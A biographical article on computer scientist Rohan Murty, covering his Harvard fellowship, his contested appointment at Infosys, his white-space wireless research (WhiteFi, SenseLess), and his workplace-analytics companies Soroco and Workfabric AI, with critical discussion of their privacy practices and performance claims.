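# Rohan Murty: wireless research, Soroco and the Murty Classical Library of India

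## Education, fellowships and the year at Infosys

Rohan Narayana Murty is an Indian computer scientist and entrepreneur. He founded two software companies, Soroco in 2014 and later Workfabric AI, whose products analyse how people in large organisations work. He also endowed the Murty Classical Library of India, a series of translations published by Harvard University Press. His father, N. R. Narayana Murthy, co-founded Infosys, one of India's largest software companies. Rohan spells the family name without the "h".

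Murty trained as a researcher in wireless networks and for most of his youth expected to become a professor. Between his doctorate in 2011 and the start of Soroco, he held two research posts and spent a year in his father's office at Infosys. Investors and the Indian business press questioned the Infosys appointment from the beginning.

### From Bangalore to a Harvard doctorate

Murty is from Hubballi, in the southern Indian state of Karnataka. He attended Bishop Cotton Boys' School in Bangalore and left for the United States after his final school exams. He received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Cornell University in 2005, then began doctoral study at Harvard. As a student, he interned at Microsoft Research.

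He was still a doctoral candidate when he spoke at New York University on 4 April 2011, and he received his PhD later that year. His thesis dealt with wireless networks that use parts of the radio spectrum their owners leave idle. The biography in NYU's announcement of the talk, *Opportunistic Wireless Network Architectures* (2011), lists a best paper award for the thesis work at SIGCOMM 2009, a leading conference on computer networking. It also lists a Microsoft Research Graduate Fellowship, a Siebel Scholars Fellowship and a Jim Gray Seed Grant. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, but outside bodies gave these honours, and an audience of computer scientists would have known their standing. Infosys (2013) added that he had held fellowships at MIT and Caltech and had written several papers and patents.

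After his doctorate, Murty spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, according to *Better Together*, Hahn's (2026) profile for Harvard's graduate school. That year must have been 2011–12, because he returned to Harvard as a Junior Fellow in 2012.

### The Society of Fellows

The Harvard Society of Fellows gives Junior Fellows, who are scholars early in their careers, three years of funding to pursue research of their own choosing in any department of the university, "free from formal requirements". According to UT Austin's *Funding Opportunity* for the 2017 round, candidates must be nominated, usually by former teachers, and a body of Senior Fellows chooses among them. Successful candidates were expected to be as strong as those who win junior faculty posts at leading universities, and the award that year was $77,000.

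Biographies of Murty commonly describe him as the second computer scientist elected to the Harvard Society of Fellows, after Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. The Society's list for the 1950s confirms that Minsky was a Junior Fellow from 1954 to 1957, under "Physics, AI & Computer Science". Murty's place in the order is much harder to confirm. The index of the Society's *Past Junior Fellows* groups computer science with physics and AI, and the Society gives no field for many people, including Murty and every fellow who started in the 1980s. These lists alone are therefore not enough to count the computer scientists.

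At least one other Junior Fellow, William Bossert (1962 to 1966), has a serious claim to second place. The Harvard Society of Fellows files him under mathematics, but Harvard Magazine's *Partial list of significant early Harvard computer-sciences faculty and students* (2020) lists him as the creator of a general education course called "Automatic Computing". Among the less clear cases is Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist whose later work at MIT has much to do with computing and who started in 1989, according to the Society.

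Whether Murty was the second computer scientist in the Society depends on what makes someone a computer scientist. If it takes a degree in the subject, Minsky does not count, because his doctorate was in mathematics, and Murty might have been the first. If a person's work is what matters, Bossert has a good claim and Murty is third at best. Murty is second only if Minsky is classed by his reputation and Bossert by the field listed in the Society's files. The statement is defensible, but the Society's records do not establish it.

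The length of his stay is also uncertain. The Harvard Society of Fellows' list for 2010–2019 places Murty among those who began in 2012 but omits his years of service, which it gives for many of his contemporaries. A full term would have run to 2015. Hahn gives him two years in the Society, while one biography has him on leave from 2013 to 2015, which would mean he spent only one year in residence. Taking leave was not unusual. The Society's records list the historian Abhishek Kaicker as serving in 2013–14 and 2015–16, and its current roster, *Society of Fellows 2026/2027* (2026), also marks fellows who are on leave.

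Murty worked in his father's office at Infosys from June 2013 to June 2014, so he is very unlikely to have been in regular residence at Harvard during the 2013–14 academic year. His residence is reasonably certain only for 2012–13. The two years Hahn reports most likely run from 2012 to 2014 and include the time at Infosys, which the profile omits. Murty could instead have returned to Harvard for 2014–15, but by then he was starting Soroco.

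### Executive assistant to the chairman

Infosys is a software consulting and outsourcing company headquartered in Bangalore. Narayana Murthy started it in 1981, according to a June 2013 Infosys shareholder notice, and served as its chief executive. By mid-2013 it had annual revenue of about $7 billion, more than 150,000 employees and clients in over 30 countries.

Infosys was also in difficulty when its board brought Narayana Murthy back as executive chairman on 1 June 2013, for a planned term of five years. K. V. Kamath, who gave up the chairmanship to make room for him, attributed the decision to the challenges facing the industry and the company, and to shareholders "large and small" who had asked for stronger executive leadership. Narayana Murthy described the call as "sudden, unexpected, and most unusual".

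At the same meeting he asked for a chairman's office, with a team he would choose himself, so that he could work more effectively. The team was to include his son as executive assistant. The board agreed, subject to the necessary approvals. Murty's term would end whenever his father's did. His pay would be one rupee a year, at his own request. His father was to draw the same amount, and the two next most senior executives, S. Gopalakrishnan and S. D. Shibulal, had also asked for it. Murty did not need a salary, since a press estimate at the time put his own Infosys shares at $347 million.

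The company described his duties only in broad terms. According to Business Standard's *Rohan Murty debuts at Infosys*, he would mainly help his father with day-to-day business and had never held any role at the firm before.

In August 2013, People Matters' *Rohan Murty set to become vice president at Infosys* relayed a news agency report that the company would soon designate him a vice president. Asked whether this had already happened, an Infosys spokesperson said the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which administers Indian company law, had yet to approve his appointment. His original appointment was therefore still awaiting approval more than two months after the board had agreed to it.

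He probably never used the new title. Rediff's *Will Rohan Murty get a bigger role in Infosys?* (2013) reported that on 11 October Shibulal, then chief executive, still described him as an executive assistant. Infosys gave him no title when it announced his departure the following June. Biographical notes that call him a vice president of Infosys rely on a plan that the company had not confirmed.

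### The objection to the appointment

Critics complained that a company with outside shareholders had hired the chairman's son because the chairman asked for him. The qualifications Infosys listed were academic, in wireless and mobile computing, and included no management experience. Firstpost's *Meet one of India's richest executive assistants*, written the day after the announcement, treated the appointment as the next generation's entry into Infosys.

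The larger worry was succession. In March 2014, Business Standard's *Missing in action* recalled the "unspoken question" of whether Narayana Murthy was grooming his son to take charge one day, which still concerned investors. At a meeting with management on the Infosys campus, an analyst began asking Murty about his aspirations, but neither the analyst nor Narayana Murthy knew that his son was not in the room.

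Narayana Murthy answered that his son would have no leadership role and that having him as an assistant would make Murthy himself more effective. In his October interview with the television channel CNBC TV18, Shibulal said that Murty's role was the one his father had set out and that "he is performing that role". Shibulal also confirmed that investors had raised the matter and said the company had responded to them.

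This reply answered concerns about money and power reasonably well. At one rupee a year the post cost shareholders next to nothing, and because Murty's term was tied to his father's, he had no claim to stay on after him. But the reply did not explain how Murty was chosen. Infosys mentioned no other candidates and no assessment by anyone outside the family, only a request from the chairman and the board's consent. One can argue that a personal assistant holds a position of trust, so a chairman may reasonably choose someone he knows well. Anyone who argues this accepts that the family tie was a reason for the choice, though, and an assistant in that office sits close to decisions that affect every shareholder.

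The fear about succession was not borne out. On 12 June 2014 Infosys named Vishal Sikka, who had recently left the executive board of the German software company SAP, as its next chief executive (Infosys, 2014). Kamath said that the nominations committee had used a "rigorous selection process" with the help of international search firms. Murty had been appointed as the chairman's assistant without such a process. Narayana Murthy would step down as executive chairman on 14 June, four years ahead of schedule, and remain as non-executive chairman until October. The company dissolved his office on the same day. Its other members took new roles at Infosys, while Murty, whose appointment ended with his father's, left the company.

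Little is known about what Murty did in his just over a year at Infosys. The announcements of his appointment and departure mention no specific project, product or decision he worked on. In his farewell remarks, Narayana Murthy thanked the members of his office together, without singling out his son. The nearest thing to a public assessment is Shibulal's assurance that Murty was performing his role, and Shibulal was a chief executive serving under Murty's father. Much of an assistant's work leaves no public record, so the lack of detail does not show that he did little, but any larger claim about his influence at Infosys needs other evidence.

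### Leaving academic life

Murty has said that his doubts about an academic career predated his job at Infosys. He told Hahn in March 2026 that by sixth or seventh grade he had been "quite certain" he would get a PhD and become a professor. He said there had been teachers in his family for six or seven generations on his mother's side and four on his father's. His father talked to him about Alan Turing and George Boole, and he spent hours doing mathematics with his mother.

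He lost that certainty as he was finishing the doctorate. He said he first asked himself whether he wanted to do something else when he was "literally in the middle of my academic job interviews". He gave the NYU talk in April 2011, during the season when American computer science departments interview candidates, although NYU listed it as an ordinary colloquium. Courses in the humanities had already led him to ask what his research was for.

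This recollection comes from a friendly profile by his old university fifteen years later, and the dates suggest a more gradual change than it describes. After those interviews he took two more academic posts, at MIT and in the Society of Fellows, and Infosys still introduced him as a Junior Fellow in June 2013. He seems to have moved away from academic life over about three years. Hahn writes that his interest in a life outside academia "had not abated" by the end of the fellowship.

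Murty says Soroco came from "a series of accidents" and from conversations with friends, which led them to ask whether they could use AI to build automated management consultants. It is unclear from the profile what part his year at Infosys played, though a company with more than 150,000 employees would have given him a close view of the office work that Soroco later studied.

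## Doctoral research on wireless and sensor networks

In his 2011 thesis, *Opportunistic Wireless Network Architectures*, Murty studied how devices could use idle radio frequencies without disturbing the licence holders, whom engineers call incumbents. Regulators have assigned most useful frequencies to particular users, such as television stations, mobile operators and the military, but many of these users transmit only in some places or at some times.

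He concentrated on white spaces, the television channels that no licensed user occupies at a given place and time. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened them to unlicensed devices in November 2008. Television frequencies are lower than those of ordinary Wi-Fi, so the signals travel farther and pass more easily through walls. *A Comprehensive Survey on Networking over TV White Spaces* (Rahman and Saifullah, 2018) gives the range of a single link as up to 8 kilometres at a tenth of a watt. In the April 2011 talk that NYU announced, Murty presented two systems for this band. WhiteFi devices detect licensed users by radio, while SenseLess devices look them up in a database.

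### From sensors to spectrum

Murty's early papers, listed in the bibliography *Rohan Murty*, include one from 2005 on locating both the sensors in a network and the events they detect, and one from 2006 on sensing at the scale of the internet. In 2008 he worked on CitySense, a project to place wireless sensors around Cambridge, Massachusetts. That year he also published on office Wi-Fi, with co-authors including Ranveer Chandra of Microsoft Research.

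Dyson (2010) is a design for wireless local networks in which laptops and access points send their measurements to a central controller that manages the whole network. WhiteFi applies a similar idea to spectrum. Devices in different places report which channels are free there, and one device chooses the channel for all of them.

### Why ordinary Wi-Fi would fail in the television band

WhiteFi is a Wi-Fi-like network in which one access point, such as a home router, serves several clients, such as laptops. Bahl, Chandra and colleagues presented it at the SIGCOMM conference in *White Space Networking with Wi-Fi like Connectivity* (2009), which won the best paper award. Most earlier researchers had worked on detecting incumbent users of the spectrum or on linking just two devices. The team measured the television band and found three obstacles to a larger network.

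Channel availability differs over short distances. The researchers measured the spectrum inside nine buildings in an area of about 0.9 by 0.2 kilometres, which a single access point could cover. For a typical pair of buildings, about seven of the 30 usable channels were free in one and occupied in the other. An access point that checks only its own surroundings may therefore pick a channel that one of its clients must not use.

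The free channels are also fragmented. Each US television channel is 6 MHz wide, and a network can carry more data if it joins several neighbouring channels. The team used public data on television stations to estimate which channels would be free in ten large cities, ten fast-growing suburbs and ten small towns after the 2009 switch to digital broadcasting. Some rural areas would have up to 16 free channels in a row, but cities would have much shorter runs. WhiteFi can therefore transmit at widths of 5, 10 or 20 MHz.

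Finally, channel availability changes over time, because anyone may switch on a wireless microphone without warning. To measure the harm from brief transmissions, the team placed a microphone receiver and a WhiteFi device in a sealed test chamber and sent a 70-byte packet every tenth of a second, at a millionth of a watt. A standard score of speech quality fell by 0.9 points, and listeners can notice a drop of just 0.1. The antennas stood only a few feet apart, so the effect in a normal room might be smaller. Still, the result was a reason not to let devices use the microphone's channel to negotiate a move to another one.

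### Choosing a channel

Each WhiteFi device keeps a list of the channels that incumbents occupy around it. The clients send their lists to the access point, which rules out every channel on any of them. It then scores each remaining combination of position and width by estimating how much data the network could carry there.

The estimate starts with single television channels. If other networks keep a channel busy for a fraction A of the time, and B competing access points use it, a device can expect this share of it:

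share = max(1 − A, 1/(B + 1))

The first term is the channel time left unused. The second is a device's fair share of the time among all contenders, which it can expect even on a channel that is always busy. The formula uses the larger of the two.

A wide WhiteFi channel overlaps several television channels, and traffic on any of them gets in its way. The score therefore multiplies the shares together and scales the result by the width W:

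score = (W / 5 MHz) × (product of the shares)

Bahl and colleagues give the example of a 20 MHz channel that overlaps five television channels. Three are empty, so each has a share of 1. The fourth has one competing access point and is busy 90% of the time, so its share is 0.5, the larger of 0.1 and 0.5. The fifth also has one competitor but is busy only 20% of the time, so its share is 0.8, the larger of 0.8 and 0.5. The score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the channel should carry about 1.6 times as much as an empty 5 MHz channel. An empty 10 MHz channel scores 2, so the access point would do better to choose it, even though it is half as wide.

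Conditions differ from place to place, so the clients also send their traffic measurements to the access point, which calculates a score for each client as well as for itself. With N clients, it multiplies its own score by N, adds the clients' scores and picks the channel with the highest total. Its own score gets as much weight as all the clients' scores combined because most traffic flows from the access point to the clients.

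### Finding an access point

Variable widths make it harder for a client to find the network. A Wi-Fi radio can decode a signal only if it is set to the right centre frequency and the right width, and WhiteFi has 84 possible combinations, which take a long time to try.

The team's solution, SIFT (Signal Interpretation before Fourier Transform), determines a signal's width from its timing, without decoding it. In Wi-Fi, a receiver waits for a fixed gap after each data packet and then sends a brief acknowledgement. At 20 MHz the gap lasts 10 microseconds, and both the gap and the acknowledgement double in length each time the width halves. A second radio records the signal's strength about once every microsecond. SIFT averages five readings at a time, enough to smooth out dips within a packet but too few to hide the gap, and matches the timing to a width. A WhiteFi access point regularly announces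 itself with a packet called a beacon, and it sends a short extra packet after each one so that the same method works on beacons.

SIFT can also detect a wide signal from any television channel the signal covers, which allows a faster search called J-SIFT. The client first jumps five channels at a time to look for 20 MHz networks, then three at a time for 10 MHz ones, and finally checks the remaining channels. After finding a network, it must still locate its exact centre frequency.

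A plain scan from one end of N channels takes N/2 steps on average and J-SIFT takes (N + 5)/3, so J-SIFT is faster when there are more than ten channels. (One line of the paper divides by 4, but only 3 agrees with its general formula.) For all 30 channels, J-SIFT needs about 12 steps on average and the plain scan 15. Trying every width on every channel would take about 45.

The researchers tested the search on two prototype devices, which they restricted to the channels expected to be free in real cities, suburbs and towns. J-SIFT found the access point 34% faster than the exhaustive search in cities, and in less than a third of the time in rural areas. The gain is smaller in cities because the stretches of free channels there are short.

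### Making way for a microphone

The access point reserves a narrow backup channel and includes that channel's position in every beacon. A client that detects a microphone on the main channel immediately stops transmitting there and moves to the backup channel, where it sends short signals called chirps that list the channels free at its location. The access point's second radio checks the backup channel periodically. When it picks up a chirp, the network chooses a new main channel by the usual scoring. If an incumbent is also using the backup channel, the client chirps on any other free channel, and the access point periodically scans all of them to find the chirp.

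In a test with one access point and one client, the researchers switched on a microphone near the client, and the connection resumed within 4 seconds. Up to 3 of those seconds passed before the access point's next check, so more frequent checks would probably have shortened the delay.

### How far the tests go

Most of the evidence on data rates comes from a simulator. Bahl and colleagues had few prototypes and no FCC licence to transmit in the television bands, so they ran the real system on one floor of a building at no more than 1 milliwatt. The FCC limit they cite is 40 milliwatts.

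In the simulations, the researchers added more and more competing networks and compared WhiteFi with an ideal algorithm that was given the best single channel for each run in advance. WhiteFi's throughput, the amount of data it delivered per second, always stayed within 14% of the ideal. When the competing traffic came and went, WhiteFi outperformed the ideal algorithm because it could change channels during a run and the ideal algorithm could not.

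Another simulation showed a weakness of putting every device on one channel. The researchers gave ten clients and their access point increasingly different lists of free channels. Once each entry had more than a 10% chance of differing from the common list, no wide stretch of spectrum was free for all the devices, and throughput fell to that of a single television channel.

The trial on real hardware was much smaller, with one access point and one client. When the researchers created traffic on the channels in use, the network moved from a 20 MHz channel to a 10 MHz one and then a 5 MHz one, and moved back as the traffic stopped. This confirms that the scoring works on real radios, but is little evidence of how the network would perform over a kilometre or with many users. The team also assumed that the devices could detect incumbents reliably, and left that problem to others.

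### SenseLess: replacing detection with a database

Reliable detection is hard because a device may be out of reach of a television tower while a nearby viewer is not. To avoid interfering with that viewer's reception, the device has to detect signals far too weak for a television to use. WhiteFi's scanner could detect broadcasts roughly a thousand times weaker than a television needs, but such sensitive equipment makes every device more expensive and can raise false alarms.

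The FCC's 2008 rules required many devices both to sense incumbents and to consult a database of them. In 2010, as Rahman and Saifullah explain, new rules made the database the main method and sensing optional. In response, Murty, Chandra and colleagues designed a network whose devices do no sensing (*SenseLess*, 2011).

A SenseLess device relies on a central service to learn which channels are free at its location. The service combines an up-to-date database of incumbent spectrum users with a model of how radio signals spread, and it sends updates to the devices. Murty and colleagues built and deployed the system and compared its predictions with spectrum measurements. They also saw the database as a way to manage spectrum actively, whereas the FCC had treated it only as a store of information about incumbents.

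The FCC's database covers places where licensed microphones are in regular or scheduled use, but it does not cover a microphone that someone switches on unexpectedly. WhiteFi's backup channel was designed for that case.

A database may also exclude spectrum that is free. In *Revisiting TVWS for Rural Broadband*, a field study in central Iowa, Shahid, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) measured 90 MHz of free television spectrum, of which the official database allowed only 18 MHz for high-power use over a wide area. They attribute the gap to cautious models of signal spread and safety margins that ignore the local terrain. They did not test SenseLess itself, but the commercial databases work on the same principle.

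### Murty's share of the work

Murty and his Harvard supervisor, Matt Welsh, wrote the WhiteFi paper with Victor Bahl, Ranveer Chandra and Thomas Moscibroda of Microsoft Research. The paper lists all five alphabetically, so the order does not show who did the most work. Welsh (2009) wrote that Murty gave the conference talk, which suggests Murty had a central role but does not show who had which idea.

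Important parts of the system predated Murty's involvement. Chandra, Bahl and two others had described the hardware in 2007. The method for changing a channel's width came from a 2008 paper by Chandra, Moscibroda, Bahl and two others. The 2009 paper added the channel scoring, SIFT and the use of chirps, and all five authors share the credit for these.

Murty's role in SenseLess is clearer. He is listed first among its four authors, who are not in alphabetical order. In computer science, the first author in such a list is usually the person who did most of the work.

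He also co-wrote *A Campus-Wide Testbed over the TV White Spaces* (2011) with Chandra, Moscibroda and three others, including George Nychis, who worked on white spaces as a Microsoft intern. The testbed covered most of Microsoft's campus in Redmond, about a mile across, and supplied internet access to a staff shuttle. The 2009 research had been limited to a single floor.

### What became of white-space networking

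Ten years after WhiteFi, two of its co-authors, Chandra and Moscibroda (2019), credited the paper in *Perspective* with new research, a technical standard, government rules and a new industry. They have good grounds for the claim about research, since other groups built on the work. Rahman and Saifullah include both WhiteFi and SenseLess among the dozen systems they compare.

The claim about regulation is weaker. Chandra and Moscibroda note that the FCC's chairman visited the campus network in August 2010, shortly before the agency completed its rules. The visit may well have helped, but the FCC had already opened the white spaces in 2008, the year before WhiteFi appeared. The 2010 rules also made sensing optional, although WhiteFi depended on it. Chandra and Moscibroda also say that their research proved fears of interference unfounded, but the 2009 experiments cannot support that, because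 they used very low power and relied on the assumption that detection worked.

The IEEE 802.11af standard adapts Wi-Fi to the television band. Chandra and Moscibroda say it uses techniques from WhiteFi, and their first example is variable channel widths. Their citation for that technique is the 2008 paper, which Murty did not co-write.

In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that white spaces could provide about 80% of the broadband access that rural America lacked (RCR Wireless, 2017). Through its Airband programme, the company pledged to connect 3 million rural Americans by 2022, using white spaces alongside other technologies.

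Few people ever used white-space equipment. Shahid and colleagues, who include Chandra, report that the United States had fewer than 1,000 devices by 2015. They mainly blame uncertainty after a 2012 law led to an auction of television frequencies. Nobody knew which channels would remain, so internet providers held back and chip development slowed. The US broadcasters' association later accused supporters of citing deployments that did not exist. It found no devices listed in the official database for Colorado or Nebraska, where supporters had pointed to growing pilot projects, according to TV Technology's *NAB to FCC*. The broadcasters had an interest in keeping others out of their band, but their complaint fits the low numbers.

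In Britain the system closed in February 2024, when the last database operator withdrew. The regulator, Ofcom, told ISPreview that there were no live licences and that the operator had reported no active devices (*End of the Line for TV White Space Broadband Tech*, 2024).

The American system still exists. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Transfer of Ownership and Administration* (May 2026) approved a new operator for a white-space database for five years. Microsoft has moved on to other methods. Its *Celebrating 250 million* (2026) reported that the company had extended internet coverage to more than 299 million people and announced a partnership with the satellite service Starlink, but did not mention white spaces.

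Spectrum sharing has done better outside the television band. In a band around 3.6 GHz that the US Navy uses for radar, sensors detect the radar and a central system assigns frequencies to other users. Shahid and colleagues count 400,403 devices in this band by 2024. Chandra and Moscibroda trace some of the system's techniques to WhiteFi, although its central coordination is closer to SenseLess.

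The television channels are still largely unused in the countryside. Shahid and colleagues found at least one available for high-power use in 89% of US counties. They want regulators to use measurements to decide how to protect broadcasters, and see an opportunity when American broadcast licences come up for renewal between 2028 and 2031.

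## Soroco and Workfabric AI: recording how office work is done

Murty started Soroco in 2014 to see whether AI could do the work of a management consultant. Consultants often survey a company's staff to learn how it operates, but Hahn notes that only a tiny fraction of employees fill them in. Murty wanted instead to record how employees use software and have AI find the patterns.

He had worked on a similar problem at Infosys. According to a March 2015 interview in Business Standard's *Lunch with BS*, his assignment there was to find ways to measure productivity and automate work. Murty said people across the software industry resisted the idea and accused him of treating the industry as a factory. He replied that an industry with two million employees was "not artisanal work", and that if a company changed gradually, someone else would do it faster. The interview links his year at Infosys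 to Soroco more closely than Infosys's announcements at the time did.

### From software robots to Scout

Two co-founders soon joined him. One was George Nychis, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and had known Murty since they worked on wireless networks as graduate students. The other was a computer scientist from MIT. NDTV's *The Ambitious Business Plan Of Narayana Murthy's Son, Rohan Murty* (2022) names him as Arjun Narayan, while Soroco lists him as Arjun R Narayanaswamy.

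The company began as Software Robotics Corporation, and its first business was automation. An early job listing on Hired, for its fourth and fifth employees, described plans for "software robots" that would take over repetitive office tasks. The company wanted to "eliminate" manual work that needs little judgement, and estimated that companies paid $86 billion a year to outsource such work to more than three million people. Infosys is part of that outsourcing industry.

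Soroco won its first Fortune 500 client in 2015, according to HFS Research's *Soroco's Scout work graphs can streamline operations*. In a press report that Everest Group reproduces, Murty later said of this period that "we could automate what 250 people could do".

Automating a process requires knowing its steps and exceptions, which is probably one reason Soroco turned to recording work. The copyright notice for its recording product, Scout, starts in 2018, and by 2022 Scout was its main business. Murty told Hahn in 2026 that the company started with the idea of measuring office work, and he did not mention the software robots.

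Murty was chief technology officer in 2022 and still held that post in 2023, when Fortune India's *Charting the 'Work Graph' at Soroco* profiled him. Samson David was chief executive in 2022, according to company updates on Glassdoor. Munjal Jhala, who came from the software company Automation Anywhere, is now chief executive (Soroco's *Munjal Jhala*). Soroco's *Rohan Narayana Murty* lists Murty as founder and chairman.

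According to NDTV, Soroco had about 250 employees and 40 patents in late 2022, and its customers included the drugmaker Bayer, the engineering group Bosch and the food company Mars. Murty said he was in no hurry to raise outside money. Soroco now advertises more than 200 customers and "600+ patents". The patent figure may be a misunderstanding, because Murty's World Economic Forum biography, *Rohan Murty*, credits him with filing more than 600 patent *claims*. A patent usually contains many claims, each a numbered statement of what the invention covers, so about 40 patents could account for all of them.

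### From clicks to a work graph

Scout's recording program runs on each employee's computer. An administrator at the customer's company chooses which applications and websites it may record in detail. In those, it records the pages people visit, the fields they click and the text they type, according to Soroco's *Scout Privacy Policy*. By default it does not capture passwords or other masked fields. All other applications and websites are excluded by default, and Scout logs only the total time a team spends on them.

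The program then masks any text that matches its templates for sensitive information. It encrypts the data and normally uploads it to a server every five minutes, deleting the copy on the employee's computer. The server keeps the data for 12 months unless the customer chooses another period.

Next, Scout assembles the actions into tasks and the tasks into processes, according to Soroco's brochure *Discover How Your Teams Work*. Fortune India reported that Scout was early to use the transformer, the type of machine-learning model behind ChatGPT. Transformers are good at finding patterns in sequences, and a day of office work is a long sequence of actions. Scout produces the work graph, a map of the sequences of steps teams follow to get things done.

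Hahn gives the example of a large insurance company whose staff settle claims in a hundred different ways. One employee might check a policy and approve the payment in the same program, while another copies the details into a spreadsheet and emails a colleague. Each may think their method is standard. The work graph shows both methods, how common they are and where people lose time. Murty compared this to DNA sequencing in an interview with Business Today, *'We invented DNA sequencing for offices'* (2022). He said the sequences show whether 50 people in a team work in one way or 500.

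Managers use the map to decide what to change. If employees take extra steps because they do not know a feature exists, training may be enough. If they copy data between two programs that cannot exchange it, the company could automate the transfer or redesign the process. A newer Soroco product, Avali, lets managers simulate a redesigned process before they introduce it.

Soroco's main published success was with an unnamed pharmaceutical company whose customers complained about slow handling of orders, rebates and returns. Soroco told NDTV that Scout found the steps that took the most manual work, and that automating them cut processing time by 75%.

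The basic method, called "task mining", reconstructs office tasks from records of computer use. It was not new, and Microsoft, IBM and SAP all sold software for it. Murty told NDTV that Soroco's advantage was its ability to map patterns across entire teams.

### Anonymous reports, detailed recordings

Many workers object to software that records what they do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some were resisting task-timing tools, which they blame for injuries, and were asking what personal information employers collect. Amardeep Modi, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group, told NDTV in 2022 that Soroco could meet resistance from employees who feel threatened by this scrutiny.

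Soroco responds that the whole process is anonymous. According to Business Today (2022), Murty and Shreyas Karanth, a product manager at the company, argued that managers should study teams and their working conditions with empathy, and not single out individuals. On its privacy page, Soroco tells customers that Scout collects only "opted-in" data and carries "zero risks" of exposing personal information.

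The company promises less in its privacy policy, where it says that Scout "will attempt" to remove sensitive data and that "most" personal data goes through this process. If sensitive data remains, an employee can report it and have it erased. Approved Soroco engineers and analysts can see the raw recordings. Scout also holds each user's name, email address, location, role, team and department, and Soroco says in its *Scout Data Privacy FAQ* that it uses the last four to classify the recordings. In a small team, a role and a location may be enough to identify someone. The reports that managers receive are therefore much more anonymous than the recordings.

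It is also unclear how much choice employees have. Administrators decide which applications to record, and employees can only ask them to remove one. Soroco says in one place that users may pause Scout at any time, but when explaining how to opt out, it mentions pausing only while they are not doing business-related work. The customer's contract with Soroco overrides the privacy policy wherever the two conflict, and employees are not parties to that contract.

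Excluding every application by default is a safeguard, and reports on teams are less threatening than individual scores, but employees still have to trust their employer and Soroco to keep to these limits.

### The cost of switching applications

Soroco's website promotes *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?*, a study by Murty, Dadlani and Das that Harvard Business Review published in 2022. They used the work graph to follow 137 people in 20 teams at three Fortune 500 companies for up to five weeks, and recorded 3,200 days of work, or about 23 days per person.

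The researchers measured how long people took to start the next step after switching to another application or website. The average was a little over two seconds. People switched nearly 1,200 times a day, or once every 24 seconds in an eight-hour day. After 65% of switches, they switched again in less than 11 seconds.

From these numbers Murty and his co-authors concluded that people spend just under four hours a week finding their bearings after a switch. If "a little over two seconds" means 2.3 seconds, the sum works:

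1,200 switches × 2.3 seconds × 5 days = 13,800 seconds, or about 3.8 hours

That is a little over 9% of a 40-hour week, in line with the study's figure of 9%. Over a year it comes to almost five working weeks. The total depends heavily on the exact delay, and an average of 2.0 seconds would give 3.3 hours a week.

It is much less certain that all this time is wasted. A recording shows a gap between two actions, but not what the person was doing during it. Some people were probably reading the new page, waiting for it to load or thinking, and would have needed part of that time even if everything had been in one application. The measured delay is better read as an upper limit on the time lost to reorientation. The researchers also did not compare the teams with similar ones that used fewer applications, so the study cannot show how much time a company would save by combining applications.

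Most of the teams did mid- or back-office work in areas such as finance, recruiting and supply chains. This work often consists of moving data between systems. At one consumer goods company, each person involved in a single supply-chain transaction switched about 350 times among 22 applications and websites. The averages may therefore not hold for designers, programmers or salespeople.

The authors also had an interest in the result. Murty and Das worked for Soroco, which sells the measuring software, and Dadlani was chief digital officer of Mars, one of its customers. The article lists these jobs in its author notes, but it also advises companies to invest in a work graph. Soroco has advertised the study on its home page under the title *How Much Time Does Having Too Many Apps Really Waste?*, beside a promise to find "15% savings within 48 hours".

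Other researchers have found that people often switch applications on purpose. In *Task-Centric Application Switching*, Jahanlou, Vermeulen and colleagues interviewed 15 office and other knowledge workers and five software design teams, and identified 67 reasons for using several applications in a single task. One project manager preferred another program because it started faster. A maker of 3D content repeated chat messages by email because emails were easier to find later. Others switched to protect their privacy or because a colleague could not use the first program.

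The interviews do not show what share of switches are useful, and Jahanlou and colleagues also heard about lost concentration and time spent converting files. Some of the reasons for switching, such as company policy, leave workers little choice. But a switch that takes two seconds may save a minute, and the Soroco study counted only the time lost. The study acknowledges that not all switches are bad and that no single application could replace all the others.

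### Workfabric AI and ContextFabric

Scout shows managers how a team works. Murty and Nychis founded a second company, Workfabric AI, to give similar information to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Murty is the company's chief executive.

He told Hahn that Soroco's work had shown him how differently two companies can operate even if they make the same products. An agent built for "sales" or "finance" in general does not account for these differences. *Teach AI to Work Like a Member of Your Team* (Murty, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Fortune 500 retailer that bought a generic AI tool to draft contracts for negotiations with suppliers. The tool saved the team little work because it did not fit the way they prepared contracts.

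Kumar and Murty explain in *The context advantage* that a work graph would have helped such a tool. A legal team's work graph contains the clauses the team usually chooses, the systems it takes data from, the order in which people review a draft and the history of similar contracts. With this information, an agent can produce a draft that needs fewer corrections.

Workfabric AI's product, ContextFabric, supplies such information to agents as they work. People first collect a company's processes, rules and habits, and the software stores them in a searchable form. When an agent begins a task, ContextFabric gives it the relevant parts. The underlying AI model can stay the same. Selecting and structuring information for agents in this way is called context engineering.

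In August 2025 the IT services company Cognizant (2025) announced that it would deploy 1,000 context engineers over the following year and equip them with ContextFabric. The engineers would record how clients work, build the connections that deliver this information to agents, and package parts of it as "context packs" for reuse.

In the same announcement, Murty said that ContextFabric had shown "up to 3X higher accuracy" and 70% fewer hallucinations (statements that an AI model makes up). He added that results depend on the use and the implementation. Neither he nor Cognizant described a method, named the tasks or AI models, gave the number of customers, defined accuracy, or said what the results were compared with.

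The first figure also implies a poor starting point, because accuracy can triple only if the agent was right at most a third of the time before. An agent that was already right 80% of the time could improve by a quarter at most. Agents plausibly do better when they know a company's rules, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

### Does context set companies apart?

Murty and Ravi Kumar, Cognizant's chief executive, have made a broader argument from this idea. The title of their February 2026 Harvard Business Review article summarizes it: *When Every Company Can Use the Same AI Models, Context Becomes a Competitive Advantage*. In their World Economic Forum article, they explain that a technology everyone can buy no longer distinguishes any company. Companies still differ in how their people make decisions and work together, which competitors cannot easily copy.

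Others agree with at least the first half of Murty's argument. Diedrich, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that nearly nine in ten organisations use AI somewhere in their business and that most deploy the same language models. They add that companies once rushed to build websites and apps, but doing so did not automatically give them a lasting advantage. The investment firm Sequoia Capital makes almost the same case as Murty in *Partnering with Edra*, but for Edra, a rival start-up that also supplies company knowledge to agents. Both Sequoia and Murty profit if businesses accept the argument.

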